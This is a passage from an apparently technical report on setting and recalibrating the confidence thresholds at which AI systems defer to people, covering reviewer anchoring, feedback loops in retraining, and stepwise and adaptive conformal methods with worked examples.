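A system can also become overconfident when its record of results includes the help it received. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, studied risk scores that prompt people to intervene. The interventions change the outcomes, so a new score fitted to those outcomes is miscalibrated once it replaces the old one. Suppose the telephone company's assistant gets 30 percent of its draft replies to disputes wrong, but staff correct them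 and only 1 percent of the final replies are wrong. If the company refits its confidence scores to the final replies, disputes look safe and the assistant starts answering them alone. Recording whether each draft was right before staff corrected it would reveal the problem, but collecting more final replies would not.

### Reviewers who see the system's answer first

Several experiments have measured how often people miss a system's errors after seeing its answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions, look at an AI assistant's answer and its sources, and then give a final answer. In 48 of the 736 decisions, the physician was right at first and the assistant was wrong, and the physician kept the correct answer in 31 of these. Physicians kept it in 23 of the 25 cases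 where they judged that none of the sources supported the assistant's answer, compared with 8 of the 23 where they judged that at least one did. These groups are small, and physicians who were unsure of their own answer may also have found the sources more convincing.

The physicians' overall accuracy still rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. Calibration depends on labels that expose the system's errors, and labels can thus get worse at this even as they become more accurate on average.

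In the 2026 study *Stuck on Suggestions*, medical experts estimated percentages from pathology images with AI support. Wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 percent, while correct advice fixed a wrong one in 29. The 7 percent is not directly comparable with the dermatology study's finding that physicians gave up 17 of 48 correct answers, because the 560 assessments include all those in which the advice was right. Measured against all decisions, the dermatology figure is only 2.3 percent.

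Expertise reduces the problem but does not remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones. The experimenters made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, so ordinary use may produce a smaller effect.

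The clearest evidence that such labels distort a system's measured performance comes from *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025). Annotators marked the themes in quotes from community conversations about vaccination, with five people per quote and a majority vote deciding the labels. The overlap between the majority's labels and GPT-4's was 40 percent when annotators worked without suggestions, and 81 to 87 percent, depending on the interface, when they saw GPT-4's labels first. On F1, a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1, the same GPT-4 labels scored 0.47 against the independent human labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones.

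The task was subjective, so some annotators may have adopted a suggestion because it included a theme they had overlooked. An operator still couldn't tell from the higher score whether the model was reliable or merely persuasive.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) gave 2,784 participants a task with objective answers, checking emissions figures supposedly extracted by an AI from company reports. The experimenters had actually written the suggestions. Participants caught 82 percent of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, but only 31 percent of errors they could recognise only by applying the definitions in the instructions. If all of a system's errors were of the second kind and reviewers raised no false alarms, a measured error rate of 5 percent would mean an actual rate of 16 percent. Better models probably make fewer obvious slips, so their remaining errors may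 be the ones reviewers are least able to find.

False alarms have the opposite effect and raise the measured error rate. If reviewers catch 60 percent of errors but also reject 5 percent of correct answers, a system that is wrong 10 percent of the time appears to be wrong 10.5 percent of the time. If it is actually wrong 2 percent of the time, it appears to be wrong 6.1 percent of the time, so the operator would defer far too much. Poor reviewing therefore does not always make a system overconfident. But a tendency to accept the system's answers does lower the measured rate, because reviewers then catch fewer errors and raise fewer false alarms. When Beck and colleagues required participants to correct any figure they rejected, the participants missed more errors and rejected fewer correct figures.

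Some systems have no visible influence on the people who use them. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real clinics, found no systematic difference between physicians' notes from consultations with and without the chatbot's help. That test could miss occasional copying of a wrong assessment, but it suggests that effects seen in experiments may not occur in every workplace. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people's tendency to over-rely on automated output varies with the task, the interface and how accountable they are.

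### Labels that still expose errors

An operator can avoid this influence by having staff answer a random sample of questions before they see the assistant's drafts. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) explains that if the person answers first, the AI cannot affect that answer and ordinary calibration still applies. Once the two exchange answers repeatedly, the AI's earlier output changes what the person does next, and calibration on past data no longer works.

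Independent answers contain more human error, however. The physicians in the dermatology study were wrong 29 percent of the time before they saw any advice, so even a perfect assistant would have appeared to make many mistakes when scored against their answers. To catch these errors, the operator can send disagreements to a second expert without revealing which answer came from the system.

Another option is to show people the system's evidence without its conclusion. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*, using an actual deference threshold. Their AI checked the factual accuracy of 1,918 sentences, and people took over the 280 on which its confidence was 0.62 or lower. On those sentences, people who saw the AI's judgement together with its reasoning or its confidence did worse than unaided people when the AI was wrong. People who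 saw only search results and quotations were more accurate than unaided people when the AI was right (79.3 percent compared with 71.3 percent) and no less accurate when it was wrong.

The benefit disappeared as the raters gained experience. In a later round, showing them only the evidence made no significant difference, and showing them everything, including the AI's judgement and confidence, made them less accurate than when they worked unaided. An operator who tests a review interface once cannot assume that reviewers will keep catching errors at the same rate.

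### When a good record leads to less checking

If reviewers check less because they have found few errors, their own oversights will make the system look better still. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, provides a model of how much checking is worthwhile. A reviewer needs κ minutes on average to find an error if there is one, and a missed error costs M minutes more than a caught one. Checking stops paying when the believed error rate is below q₀ = κ/M. Above that level, the reviewer should continue until another minute of checking would save less than a minute on average, which means catching a share

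1 − q₀/q

of the errors, where q is the rate the reviewer believes.

Suppose the actual error rate is 10 percent, κ is 5 minutes and M is 250, so q₀ is 2 percent. A reviewer who knows the actual rate catches 80 percent of the errors and reports a rate of 8 percent. If each later reviewer takes the previous report as the truth, the reported rate falls to 7.5 percent, then 7.3, and settles at 7.2. With M = 167, the successive reports are 7.0, 5.7, 4.8, 3.7 and 1.9 percent. Checking is then no longer worthwhile, so the reported rate drops to zero while the system still gets 10 percent of its tasks wrong. The reported rate falls to zero in this way whenever M is below 200, the value at which q₀ is a quarter of the actual error rate.

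This collapse follows from Lijo's formula only if earlier reviews are the reviewers' sole source of information about errors. Customer complaints would interrupt it if customers notice the errors.

Lijo tested the first step, that a lower believed error rate leads to less checking, on an AI reviewer. The reviewer compared AI-written briefs with company filings, and its instructions stated the costs of checking and of missed errors. When Lijo told it that the briefs contained a tenth as many errors as they did, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. A wrong figure got through in 22.5 percent of briefs, compared with none when the reviewer was given the true rate. It tended to check either everything or nothing, so a small change in the reported rate could make it stop checking altogether.

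Evidence that people react in this way is weaker. Anthropic's testers blocked fewer dangerous commands after many approval requests, but fatigue could explain that. Beck and colleagues made the first three suggestions either all right or all wrong, and this had no effect on how well participants checked the next seven. Participants who generally viewed AI favourably missed more errors. Three suggestions may be too few to change anyone's habits, whereas an assistant's users may see thousands.

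### Retraining on labels the model has influenced

The operator may use reviewed answers to retrain the model as well as to set its threshold. In *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*, Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024) analysed a firm that cannot observe the correct answers. In each round, people solve tasks with the current model's help, and the firm trains the next model to reproduce their solutions. The outcome depends on how good people's assisted answers are at each level of model quality. The next model is better if people improve on the current model's answers, and worse if its mistakes lead them to give worse answers than it would alone. Model quality stops changing when people's assisted answers are only as good as the model's.

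In this theory, each new model reproduces the latest human answers perfectly. The firm therefore measures no errors, whether quality is rising, falling or staying the same, and an operator using the same labels would see no reason to defer.

To estimate the function, they gave 1,408 people ten problems each and analysed the results of 1,289. In each problem, participants chose from 18 items to fill a knapsack with the greatest value they could within a weight limit. Participants who got help saw suggestions from one of six models, whose solutions averaged between 72 and 92 percent of the best possible value.

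| Help | Value of model's solutions | Value of participants' solutions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90.9% |
| Weakest model | 72% | 89.4% |
| Strongest model | 92% | 92.6% |

People improved greatly on the weakest model, but their gain over the strongest was too small to distinguish from zero. Sühr and colleagues conclude that a firm starting anywhere in this range would settle at about 92 percent of the optimum, which is better than people alone. Participants sometimes submitted a solution worth less than the suggestion, even though the screen displayed both values. Bonuses for better solutions made no difference, but the experimenters tested them only without suggestions.

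The experiment therefore points to improvement, and the downward spiral remains a theoretical possibility. But the experiment measured single steps of the process instead of running it. The six models had learned from optimal solutions, and models trained on people's answers might make mistakes that are harder to spot. Knapsack solutions are also unusually easy to check, since anyone can compare two totals.

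In theory, even a small amount of independent data can prevent lasting errors. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, considers a language model that trains on a mixture of correct data and its own output. If a share s of each round's data is its own output, each round multiplies the model's distance from the truth by s. With s = 0.9, the distance falls to a tenth of its original value after 22 rounds. A model trained only on its own output (s = 1) keeps its errors but doesn't enlarge them. Correction is much slower if the model also trains on all the data from earlier rounds. With 10 percent correct data in each new batch, a tenfold reduction would then take on the order of ten billion rounds.

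Hardt also analyses labels that combine the truth with the model's own prediction, which reasonably describes a reviewer who leans towards the system's answer. Suppose the error rate that reviewers report is 0.6 times the actual rate plus 0.4 times the model's estimate. Repeated retraining then brings the estimate to the actual rate. But if the weights are 0.5 and 0.4, the estimate settles at 0.5/(1 − 0.4), or 83 percent of the actual rate, and more labels of the same kind don't change that. The model would still rank tasks correctly from safest to riskiest, but a threshold based on its estimates would be too low. If the operator adjusts only the threshold and never retrains the model, the reviewers keep seeing the same wrong answers, so the measured rate stays wrong even with the first set of weights.

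Xie and Zhang (2024), in *Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion about a model that labels its own training data while people adapt to it. In their example, a college uses a model to admit students. Applicants improve their applications until they just pass the previous year's standard, but only some become truly qualified by doing so. The model gives everyone who passes the label "qualified", and the college adds these labels to the training data.

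In a small example, two of the first four students in the data are qualified. Four applicants then pass, and the data record all of them as qualified, though only three are. The college also labels two more students by hand, one of them as qualified. The data now show seven qualified students out of ten, but only six are. The next model is more lenient, so more applicants pass and the overcount grows. Xie and Zhang proved that the acceptance rate rises every year, and that it approaches 100 percent if the college labels too few students by hand. In several simulations, five hand labels for every hundred model labels were too few. Under some conditions, the share of qualified applicants falls at the same time, because a lower standard gives applicants less reason to improve.

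The gap between accepted and qualified applicants does not always grow from the start. If the college's human labellers underestimate applicants, the model's growing leniency first offsets their bias. As a remedy, Xie and Zhang propose that an applicant with a 70 percent chance of being qualified be labelled qualified only 70 percent of the time. The model's labels then contain about the right share of qualified applicants, and the process stabilises. This agrees with *Data Feedback Loops* (2022), which found in experiments with images and text that models whose outputs resemble random samples from the data are often better calibrated and more stable under such feedback.

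This result differs from Hardt's mainly because the college labels every probability above its cut-off as a definite yes, whereas Hardt's model generates data in proportion to its probabilities. A company does much the same as the college when it counts every reply without a complaint as correct. If it checks one reply in twenty and assumes that the other nineteen are right, an actual error rate of 10 percent appears as 0.5 percent. It should calculate the rate from the checked replies alone.

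### Loops that end in needless deferral

When people with easy tasks leave because the system defers too often, the loop leads to too much deferral. In the running example with k = 0.3, the threshold drifted from 0.55 to 0.667, although the system would have done better without deferring at all. At each step the system is slightly overconfident, because the tasks turn out harder than those in the data used to set the threshold, but the operator responds by making it defer more.

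Predictions from the data collected at 0.667 greatly overstate how many errors the system would make without deferral, so nobody tests them by running it that way. Overconfidence after a threshold is relaxed eventually shows up as errors, at least if reviewers can find them, but excessive caution produces no similar evidence.

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of such feedback, describes a related loop in which decisions change the relative size of the groups in the data until some disappear. But no field study seems to have tracked easy tasks as they leave a system that defers too much, or hard tasks as they return to one that defers less. In Binny and Dixit's trials with simulated vehicles, calibration on old data erred in both directions.

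When a threshold changes what people send, the system could therefore become overconfident or underconfident, and each operator has to check which happens with its own users. When reviewers see the system's answer before labeling, most experiments with people suggest that their labels push it towards overconfidence, although none of these experiments followed a threshold through repeated recalibration. Good labels alone do not reveal needless deferral, because they cover only the tasks people still send. The operator has to relax the threshold to find out, and if this brings back hard tasks instead of easy ones, it is the case with the largest gap in the first table.

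## Can a threshold be relaxed in steps without exceeding the error target?

An operator can lower a threshold in steps without exceeding the error target if the starting threshold is safe, the steps are small enough, and the operator knows a limit on how strongly people respond to each step. Ordinary recalibration picks the next threshold as if people would keep sending what they send now, whereas a stepwise method leaves room for the extra errors their response could cause. Li and colleagues developed such a method for thresholds, called Performative Risk Control, and robotics researchers have developed a close counterpart for safety margins. Both methods require this limit, but nobody seems to have measured it for human users.

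### Leaving room for people's response

Performative Risk Control works as follows:

1. Set λ so high that the system defers everything and therefore makes no errors.
2. Collect n tasks that arrive under the current threshold and check the system's draft for each, including drafts it did not send.
3. Find the lowest threshold b that satisfies the condition below. If b is lower than the current λ, move to b. Otherwise leave λ where it is.
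4. Repeat from step 2 until a move is no larger than a preset amount Δλ.

The condition in step 3 is

measured error rate at b + c + τ × (current λ − b) ≤ α.

The term c allows for sampling error. The last term allows for people's response to the change in threshold, so a larger change requires the error to be further below the target. The operator chooses τ, which must be at least as large as the sensitivity γ.

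To define γ, let r(a, b) again be the error rate of threshold b on the inputs that arrive under threshold a. The sensitivity is a number γ such that, for every b and any two thresholds a₁ and a₂,

|r(a₁, b) − r(a₂, b)| ≤ γ × |a₁ − a₂|.

Li and colleagues state this for losses of any size, using the earth mover's distance between the two distributions of losses. When every loss is 0 or 1, that distance is the difference in error rates. The condition concerns only losses, so it allows any change in the tasks people send if the new tasks are as error-prone as the old ones.

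The safety proof first bounds the new threshold's error rate on the old inputs, which is at most α − τ × (size of the move) unless sampling error exceeds c. People's response to the new threshold then adds at most γ × (size of the move). Since τ is at least γ, the total is at most α.

With probability at least 1 − δ, three guarantees hold together:

- Each new threshold meets the target on the inputs that the operator used to choose it.
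- Each new threshold also meets the target on the inputs that arrive once it is in use.
- The final error rate is at least α − Δα, so the system does not defer far more than the target requires.

Here Δα = 2τΔλ + 2c. A smaller Δλ allows the procedure to end closer to the target, but it also allows more steps, which requires a larger c to cover possible sampling error at each one. Suppose α is 5 percent, τ is 0.3, Δλ is 0.01 and δ is 10 percent. There can be up to 100 steps, so the probability of failure at each step can be at most 0.1 percent. With 10,000 checked tasks per step, c is about 0.7 percentage points and the final error rate is between 3 and 5 percent. With 1,000 tasks, c is 2.3 points, and the third guarantee no longer rules out an error rate of zero.

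Conformal Policy Control, the method of Prinster and colleagues, also begins with safe behaviour, but it calculates how the agent's own choices will change the data. Li and colleagues' method needs only a limit on the change, so it can, in principle, cover changes in what people send.

### The running example in steps

In one version of the running example, more deferral leads people to send fewer hard tasks (k = −0.3). At λ = 1, the tasks they send are so easy that the system would get only 1 percent of them wrong. Ordinary recalibration would therefore end deferral at once, and the error rate would rise to 25 percent as the hard tasks came back.

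The table shows what happens with τ = 0.3, no sampling error and enough time for people to adjust after each move. The third and fourth columns always add up to the target of 5 percent.

| Recalibrations so far | λ | Error rate predicted from the previous data | Allowance for people's response | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | – | – | 0.0% |
| 1 | 0.839 | 0.2% | 4.8% | 0.2% |
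| 2 | 0.683 | 0.3% | 4.7% | 1.4% |
| 3 | 0.579 | 1.9% | 3.1% | 3.2% |
| 4 | 0.532 | 3.6% | 1.4% | 4.2% |
| 5 | 0.512 | 4.4% | 0.6% | 4.7% |

The threshold approaches its stable value of 0.5, and the error rate never exceeds 5 percent. Moving only part of the way to each recommended threshold would also end the oscillation, but the error rate could exceed 5 percent. For example, moving halfway from λ = 0.8 to the recommended value of 0 would give an error rate of 7.8 percent.

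Sampling error makes the procedure stop at a more cautious threshold. With 10,000 checked tasks per step and the settings above, it typically stops after seven recalibrations at λ = 0.53, where the error rate is 4.2 percent. The error rate among tasks the system acts on is higher, rising from 1 percent at λ = 0.839 to almost 10 percent at λ = 0.512.

The third guarantee does not ensure that the procedure finds the best threshold. When more deferral drives easy tasks away (k = 0.3), the stable thresholds are 0, 0.5 and 0.667. Starting from full deferral, the procedure stops near 0.667, where the error rate is exactly 5 percent. If the system deferred nothing, its error rate would be only 1 percent. Li and colleagues say that, with large samples, their final threshold is the least cautious one possible. That is true only if every lower threshold would push the error rate above the target once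 people have responded to it.

In this case, with a slightly looser target of 5.3 percent, the procedure could relax the threshold all the way to 0, because the error rate between the stable thresholds peaks at 5.2 percent. But some steps would be only about 0.002, so an operator who stopped when steps fell below 0.01 would stop before reaching 0.

Starting at full deferral can also be a problem. A telephone company can have staff answer every call for a while, but users of a coding agent that asks about every step may leave for good. The safety proof holds for any starting threshold that already meets the target, so an operator already running a cautious system can start from its current threshold.

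### Simulated loan applicants

Li and colleagues tested the method on a public dataset of loan applicants. A model predicted each applicant's chance of a serious delinquency, meaning a long delay in repaying a debt. The system automatically accepted applicants whose predicted chance was at most 1 − λ and sent the rest to a person. It made an error when it accepted someone who later had a serious delinquency.

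The simulation represented applicants' responses by lowering a person's predicted chance by 0.3 whenever that would get them accepted, without changing whether they repaid. The sensitivity γ was then at most 1.38, which is the share of applicants with a delinquency (0.432) times the highest concentration of their predictions around any one value (3.20). Concentration matters because moving a threshold affects more applicants when more predictions are close to it.

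The target α was 0.3, with δ = 0.1 and 2,000 applicants per step. With τ at 1 or 2, almost every run ended with an error rate between 0.218 and 0.3, the intended range. A larger τ led to smaller steps and longer runs. Several values of τ below 1.38, including 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0, also kept the final error rate under control. As τ decreased, the share of runs that ended outside the intended range rose above 10 percent somewhere between τ = 0.5 and τ = 0.2.

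These results confirm that the procedure works when its assumptions hold, but the experimenters could calculate γ because they had written the response. The target was also very loose. It allowed errors on 30 percent of all applicants, so the system could accept about 70 percent of those who would have a delinquency.

A second experiment used the full dataset, in which only 6.4 percent of applicants had a delinquency, and assigned each delinquency a random loss between 0 and 1. It aimed to limit the average loss among the worst 10 percent of cases. If people's response affects only those cases, it changes their average ten times as much as the overall average, so τ must be ten times the sensitivity. The sensitivity was at most 0.205, so the guarantee required a τ of at least 2.05. Even with 10,000 applicants per step, the guaranteed range was wide, from 0.13 to 0.25. Every run shown with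 τ at about 2 ended within that range.

### A car and a pedestrian

A robot faces the same problem when others react to its movements. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, studied a simulated car passing a pedestrian. The car avoids every path that stays within a radius r of the pedestrian's predicted path. As with the margins in Binny and Dixit's trials, changing r also changes the prediction errors.

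In each round, the car drives many times with the current radius r. Conformal calibration then gives a radius q that would have been wide enough for, say, 90 percent of such drives. The next radius r′ has to cover q plus any change in the pedestrian's behaviour:

r′ ≥ q + κ × |r′ − r|.

The number κ combines a limit on how much the car's controls can change per unit change in the radius with a limit on how much the pedestrian's path can change per unit change in the controls. This method adds its allowance to the radius, whereas Li and colleagues add theirs to the error rate.

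If κ is below 1, the smallest radius that satisfies the condition is

- (q + κr)/(1 + κ) if q is at most r, so the radius can shrink;
- (q − κr)/(1 − κ) if q is larger than r, so the radius has to grow.

Suppose κ is 0.5. If the current radius is 2 metres and the drives show that 1 metre would have been enough, the next radius is 1.33 metres. If the current radius is 1 metre and the drives show that 1.2 metres is necessary, the next radius is 1.4 metres. The car therefore shrinks its radius by less than the drives alone would justify and enlarges it by more. If κ were 1 or more, each metre added to the radius could raise the required radius by at least a metre, and the car might never reach a large enough radius.

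With high probability, the radius is wide enough in the next round, even before the process has settled. Binny and Dixit's repeated calibration had no such allowance, and in their two-vehicle trial the share of positions outside the margin exceeded its limit in the second round. The guarantee also requires a safe starting radius and a planner that can find a path with the new radius.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues proved that the radius converges if κ is below 1/3. Each round then multiplies the distance to the stable radius by at most 2κ/(1 − κ), apart from sampling error. If the calibrated radius is off by at most C in every round, the final radius is off by at most C/(1 − 3κ), which is 2.5C for κ = 0.2 and 10C for κ = 0.3.

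This condition is stricter than necessary for a car that starts out too cautious. Without sampling error, the radius under the first formula stays above its stable value, and its distance from that value is multiplied by at most 2κ/(1 + κ) each round. That factor is below 1 whenever κ is, so the radius still settles at the stable value.

In the simulation, the radius and the car's performance settled after a few rounds of 1,000 drives, and the car met its safety target throughout. But Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues acknowledge that κ < 1 was "sometimes violated" in these experiments. They estimated κ from small changes to the car's plan and treated it as a setting they could tune. The results therefore support the update rule as a practical method but do not test the guarantee.

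### Robots that correct their course

The car in that study followed a plan fixed at the start of each drive. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to controllers that continually react to the robot's position. Here the margin covers errors in the robot's model of its own movement, and changing the margin leads the robot into situations where that model may be more or less accurate.

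They constructed an example in which calibrating once makes a safe system unsafe. The robot has to stay to the right of a boundary, but its model reverses the effect of its controls. The original controller happens to push the robot away from the boundary, so every run is safe. Calibration on those runs correctly shows that the model's errors are large and gives a wide margin. To maintain this margin, the new controller steers in the direction that would be safe if the model were right, which drives the robot across the boundary in every run.

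The same update rule applies, but κ is harder to calculate. Its theoretical limit grows exponentially with the length of a run, because a small difference early on can lead to a large one later. An operator can estimate κ from data instead. If that estimate has a 5 percent chance of being too low, confidence in the overall guarantee falls by 5 percentage points.

In one test, a simulated robot crossed a maze of 17 obstacles. The margin was supposed to cover the model's error in 90 percent of runs.

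| Method | Runs in which the margin covered the error | Runs without a safety violation |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated once | 66.8% | 100% |
| Recalibrated each round without an allowance | 87.2% | 100% |
| Recalibrated with an allowance (κ = 0.3) | 99.8% | 100% |

Only the method with an allowance met its target, but it was far more cautious than necessary. None of the three methods caused a collision. In a second test, with an inverted pendulum, calibrating once worked well. A method can therefore work in practice even when its guarantee fails.

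Several margins can be adjusted together if each has its own allowance. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) does this for teams of different robots, such as ground vehicles and drones, with one margin for each type. A new margin for the drones may change the ground vehicles' errors, so each type's allowance accounts for how sensitive that type's errors are to changes in the margins. Cherenson and Panagou treat a whole mission as one case because robots' errors within a mission are not independent.

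### Planning for the worst response

An operator can list the ways people might respond and calibrate for the worst of them, instead of moving in small steps. *Strategic Conformal Prediction* (Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert, 2025) does this by giving each calibration case the worst score that any listed change to its input would produce. The rest of the calculation is ordinary conformal prediction.

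In the first billing example, the six highest scores were 0.97, 0.93, 0.91, 0.88, 0.84 and 0.79, and λ was the fifth. Suppose the company tries several rewordings of each old question. One raises the confidence score of the 0.84 draft to 0.90, another raises that of the 0.79 draft to 0.92, and both drafts are still wrong. The fifth-highest score is then 0.90, so λ rises from 0.84 to 0.90.

If the list includes how people would reword their requests at every possible threshold, the guarantee holds whichever threshold the operator uses. It assumes that changing the input does not change the right answer and that the original cases are still exchangeable with the new ones. It therefore covers customers who reword their questions, but not those who leave or start asking about something new.

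Csillag and colleagues tested the method on three main datasets, with simulated people who changed their inputs to mislead the model. The target was to include the right answer 90 percent of the time. The table gives the range across two ways of simulating the changes.

| Dataset | Ordinary conformal prediction | Calibrated for the worst response |
|---|---|---|
| Students at risk of dropping out | 49–57% | 90–92% |
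| Spam email | 15–29% | 87–91% |
| Online shopping | 44–47% | 88–89% |

The improvement came with larger sets of possible answers, which would mean more deferral in a deferring system. Retraining the model on altered inputs limited this increase. With ordinary calibration, retraining raised coverage only to between 40 and 76 percent, well below the target.

People may also put more effort into changing the inputs than the operator expects. In a test with the student data, the guarantee held when the simulated students made less effort than Csillag and colleagues had assumed, but could fail when they made more. If calibration already assumed a lot of effort, further effort made little difference because little was left to gain by changing the inputs again.

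### What a wrong τ costs

The sensitivity of human users is unknown, so an operator has to guess τ. The next table shows the effect of a wrong guess in the running example with k = −0.3, again without sampling error.

| τ | Threshold where the procedure ends up | Highest error rate | Recalibrations until λ is below 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.167 | 16.7% | 1 |
| 0.10 | 0.488 | 5.3% | 1 |
| 0.15 | 0.500 | 5.0% | 2 |
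| 0.30 | Approaches 0.5 | 5.0% | 4 |
| 3.00 | Approaches 0.5 | 5.0% | 39 |

A τ that is slightly too small does little harm here, but one that is much too small raises the error rate to more than three times the permitted rate. The rule never raises λ, so an operator who followed it literally would stay at 0.167. In practice, the next batch of checked tasks would reveal the problem, and the operator could return to the last safe threshold. The error rate would then fall only if people also went back to sending the tasks they had sent before.

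A τ that is too large slows the relaxation. At τ = 3, an operator who recalibrated every quarter would need almost ten years to get below 0.55, and staff would handle many tasks that the system could have done. With limited data, the procedure may not start at all, because Li and colleagues' algorithm returns full deferral if the sampling allowance is too large to permit steps of the necessary size.

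The value 0.15 works even though the sensitivity is 0.3, because the sensitivity describes the worst case across all thresholds. Changes in the tasks have their full effect on the error rate only when the system acts on every task. At thresholds of 0.5 or higher, it acts on at most half of them, so the effect is at most half as large. Values below 1.38 may also have worked for the loan applicants because the thresholds used there avoided the worst case.

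The method also assumes what Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call a stateless response, in which the same threshold always leads to the same inputs. Suppose instead that people make a quarter of the remaining adjustment each month and the operator recalibrates monthly with τ = 0.3. Each month's data then look safer than they should, because the hard tasks have not yet returned. The threshold falls to 0.307 before the measured error rate passes 5 percent, and the actual rate eventually reaches 10.9 percent. A correct τ does not prevent this, because it accounts for the response to one change in the threshold while people are still responding to several earlier ones. The operator has to wait for the inputs to stop changing before it changes the threshold again.

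### What a staged rollout can reveal

An operator can learn how the inputs respond to a lower threshold by first applying it to a small, randomly chosen group, as in the trial described earlier. If the error rate is higher than predicted from the old data, dividing the difference by the size of the threshold change gives an estimate of the sensitivity over that range.

Estimates from one range can be badly wrong for the next. In the running example, the first move, from 1 to 0.839, shows no response because the tasks are equally easy at both thresholds. An operator who therefore set τ to 0 would stop deferring and get an error rate of 25 percent. The second move suggests a sensitivity of 0.07. Using that value for the third move would take λ to 0.38, with an error rate of 8.5 percent.

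Small threshold changes are safer but, as with the slope test, harder to learn from. Suppose 1,000 tasks are checked at each of two thresholds 0.05 apart, and error rates are near 3 percent. The estimated sensitivity of the error rate to the threshold then has a standard error of 0.15, about as large as the sensitivity itself in the later steps of the example.

No number of earlier steps can rule out a jump in the error rate. In the earlier example, users send the assistant hard cases only if it defers less than 40 percent of tasks. With τ = 0.3, the first four steps take λ from 1 to 0.431 without any sign of a response from users. The fifth takes λ to 0.310, and the error rate rises from 1.1 to 17.2 percent. A staged rollout is better at limiting the damage from a wrong τ than at proving that τ is right. If only 5 percent of users get the new threshold at first, the overall error rate rises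 to just 1.9 percent, and the operator can stop there.

Changes unrelated to the threshold complicate the comparison. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) extends the theory to data that change both in response to a model and for outside reasons. If the telephone company lowers λ in the same month as it raises its prices, a comparison with the previous month mixes the two effects. The company can separate them by keeping some customers at the old threshold, provided the price rise affects both groups equally. The allowance in the stepwise method covers only the response to the threshold, so the company should also leave a margin for outside changes.

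A small difference in a pilot can also grow large if the operator keeps retraining until the system settles. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) illustrates this with a model that predicts the probability θ of an event whose actual probability is a + Lθ. The stable prediction is a/(1 − L). If L is 0.9, raising a from 0.05 to 0.06 raises the event's probability by only 1 percentage point at any given prediction, but it raises the stable prediction from 50 to 60 percent.

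They use this example to prove a general limit on guarantees at the stable point. In their result, the probability of any event can change by at most L per unit change in the model. To keep the excess error as small as it would be without feedback, an operator needs 1/(1 − L)² times as much data, which is 4 times as much for L = 0.5 and 100 times as much for L = 0.9. When L is 1 or more, no amount of data can guarantee both the error target and a useful prediction in every case that satisfies this bound.

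The result does not rule out the stepwise method, even when the sensitivity is above 1, as it may have been for the loan applicants. Mahrous and Di Pietro require a guarantee for a stable point that the operator may never have tried, but a cautious operator needs a guarantee only for the next threshold and can stop when the data no longer support another step.

They recommend weakening the feedback when it is too strong, since more data will not help. A deferring system could do this by passing deferred questions straight to staff, so that customers have less reason to change what they send when λ changes. This may be easier than measuring exactly how strongly customers would otherwise respond.

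## Does adjusting the threshold after every error avoid the problem?

An operator can adjust the threshold after every task, raising it when the system acts and is wrong and lowering it slightly otherwise. This keeps the long-run error rate over all tasks at or below the target, however people respond. It also prevents the oscillation that full recalibration can cause, as long as people respond quickly and errors are discovered soon. But the threshold may settle at a level where the system defers far more than necessary, and the operator can't tell this from the data collected there.

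### The rule and its guarantee

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed this kind of update for data that change over time in unknown ways. Their method produces sets of plausible answers and adjusts the nominal error rate behind each set. For deferral it is simpler to adjust the threshold itself, much as Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, adjust how cautiously a robot acts. After each task,

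new λ = λ + η × (err − α).

Here err is 1 if the system acted and was wrong, and 0 if it was right or deferred. The step size η determines how far λ moves.

Suppose the telephone company starts at λ = 0.84, with a target of 5 percent and η = 0.01. Each wrong reply raises λ by 0.0095, and every other question lowers it by 0.0005, so 19 questions without an error reverse the increase from one error. Staff need to check only the replies that the assistant sent, because a deferred question counts as 0 whether or not the draft was right. Full recalibration also requires them to check the deferred drafts.

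The guarantee comes from adding up the updates. After T tasks, λ has moved by η × (errors − αT) in total, so

errors = αT + (final λ − starting λ) ÷ η.

Only an error can raise λ, and the assistant can make one only while λ is below 1, so λ never rises above 1.0095. The number of wrong replies therefore never exceeds 5 percent of the questions by more than (1.0095 − 0.84) ÷ 0.01, or about 17. That is at most 1.7 percentage points after 1,000 questions and 0.17 after 10,000.

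This calculation does not depend on where the questions come from, so the sum stays the same even if customers respond to every change in λ by dropping their disputes, rewording them or sending harder ones. *Counterfactual Online Conformal Prediction Under Adaptive Logging* (Qiao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) restates the guarantee for systems whose predictions influence which outcomes enter the data, and the restated guarantee holds for every possible sequence.

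The original experiments did not test this, because the predictions could not affect the data. Gibbs and Candès predicted the volatility of share prices and the county results of the 2020 US presidential election. Their method stayed close to its 90 percent target throughout, while a fixed setting missed it badly at times, including for Fannie Mae's shares in the 2008 financial crisis.

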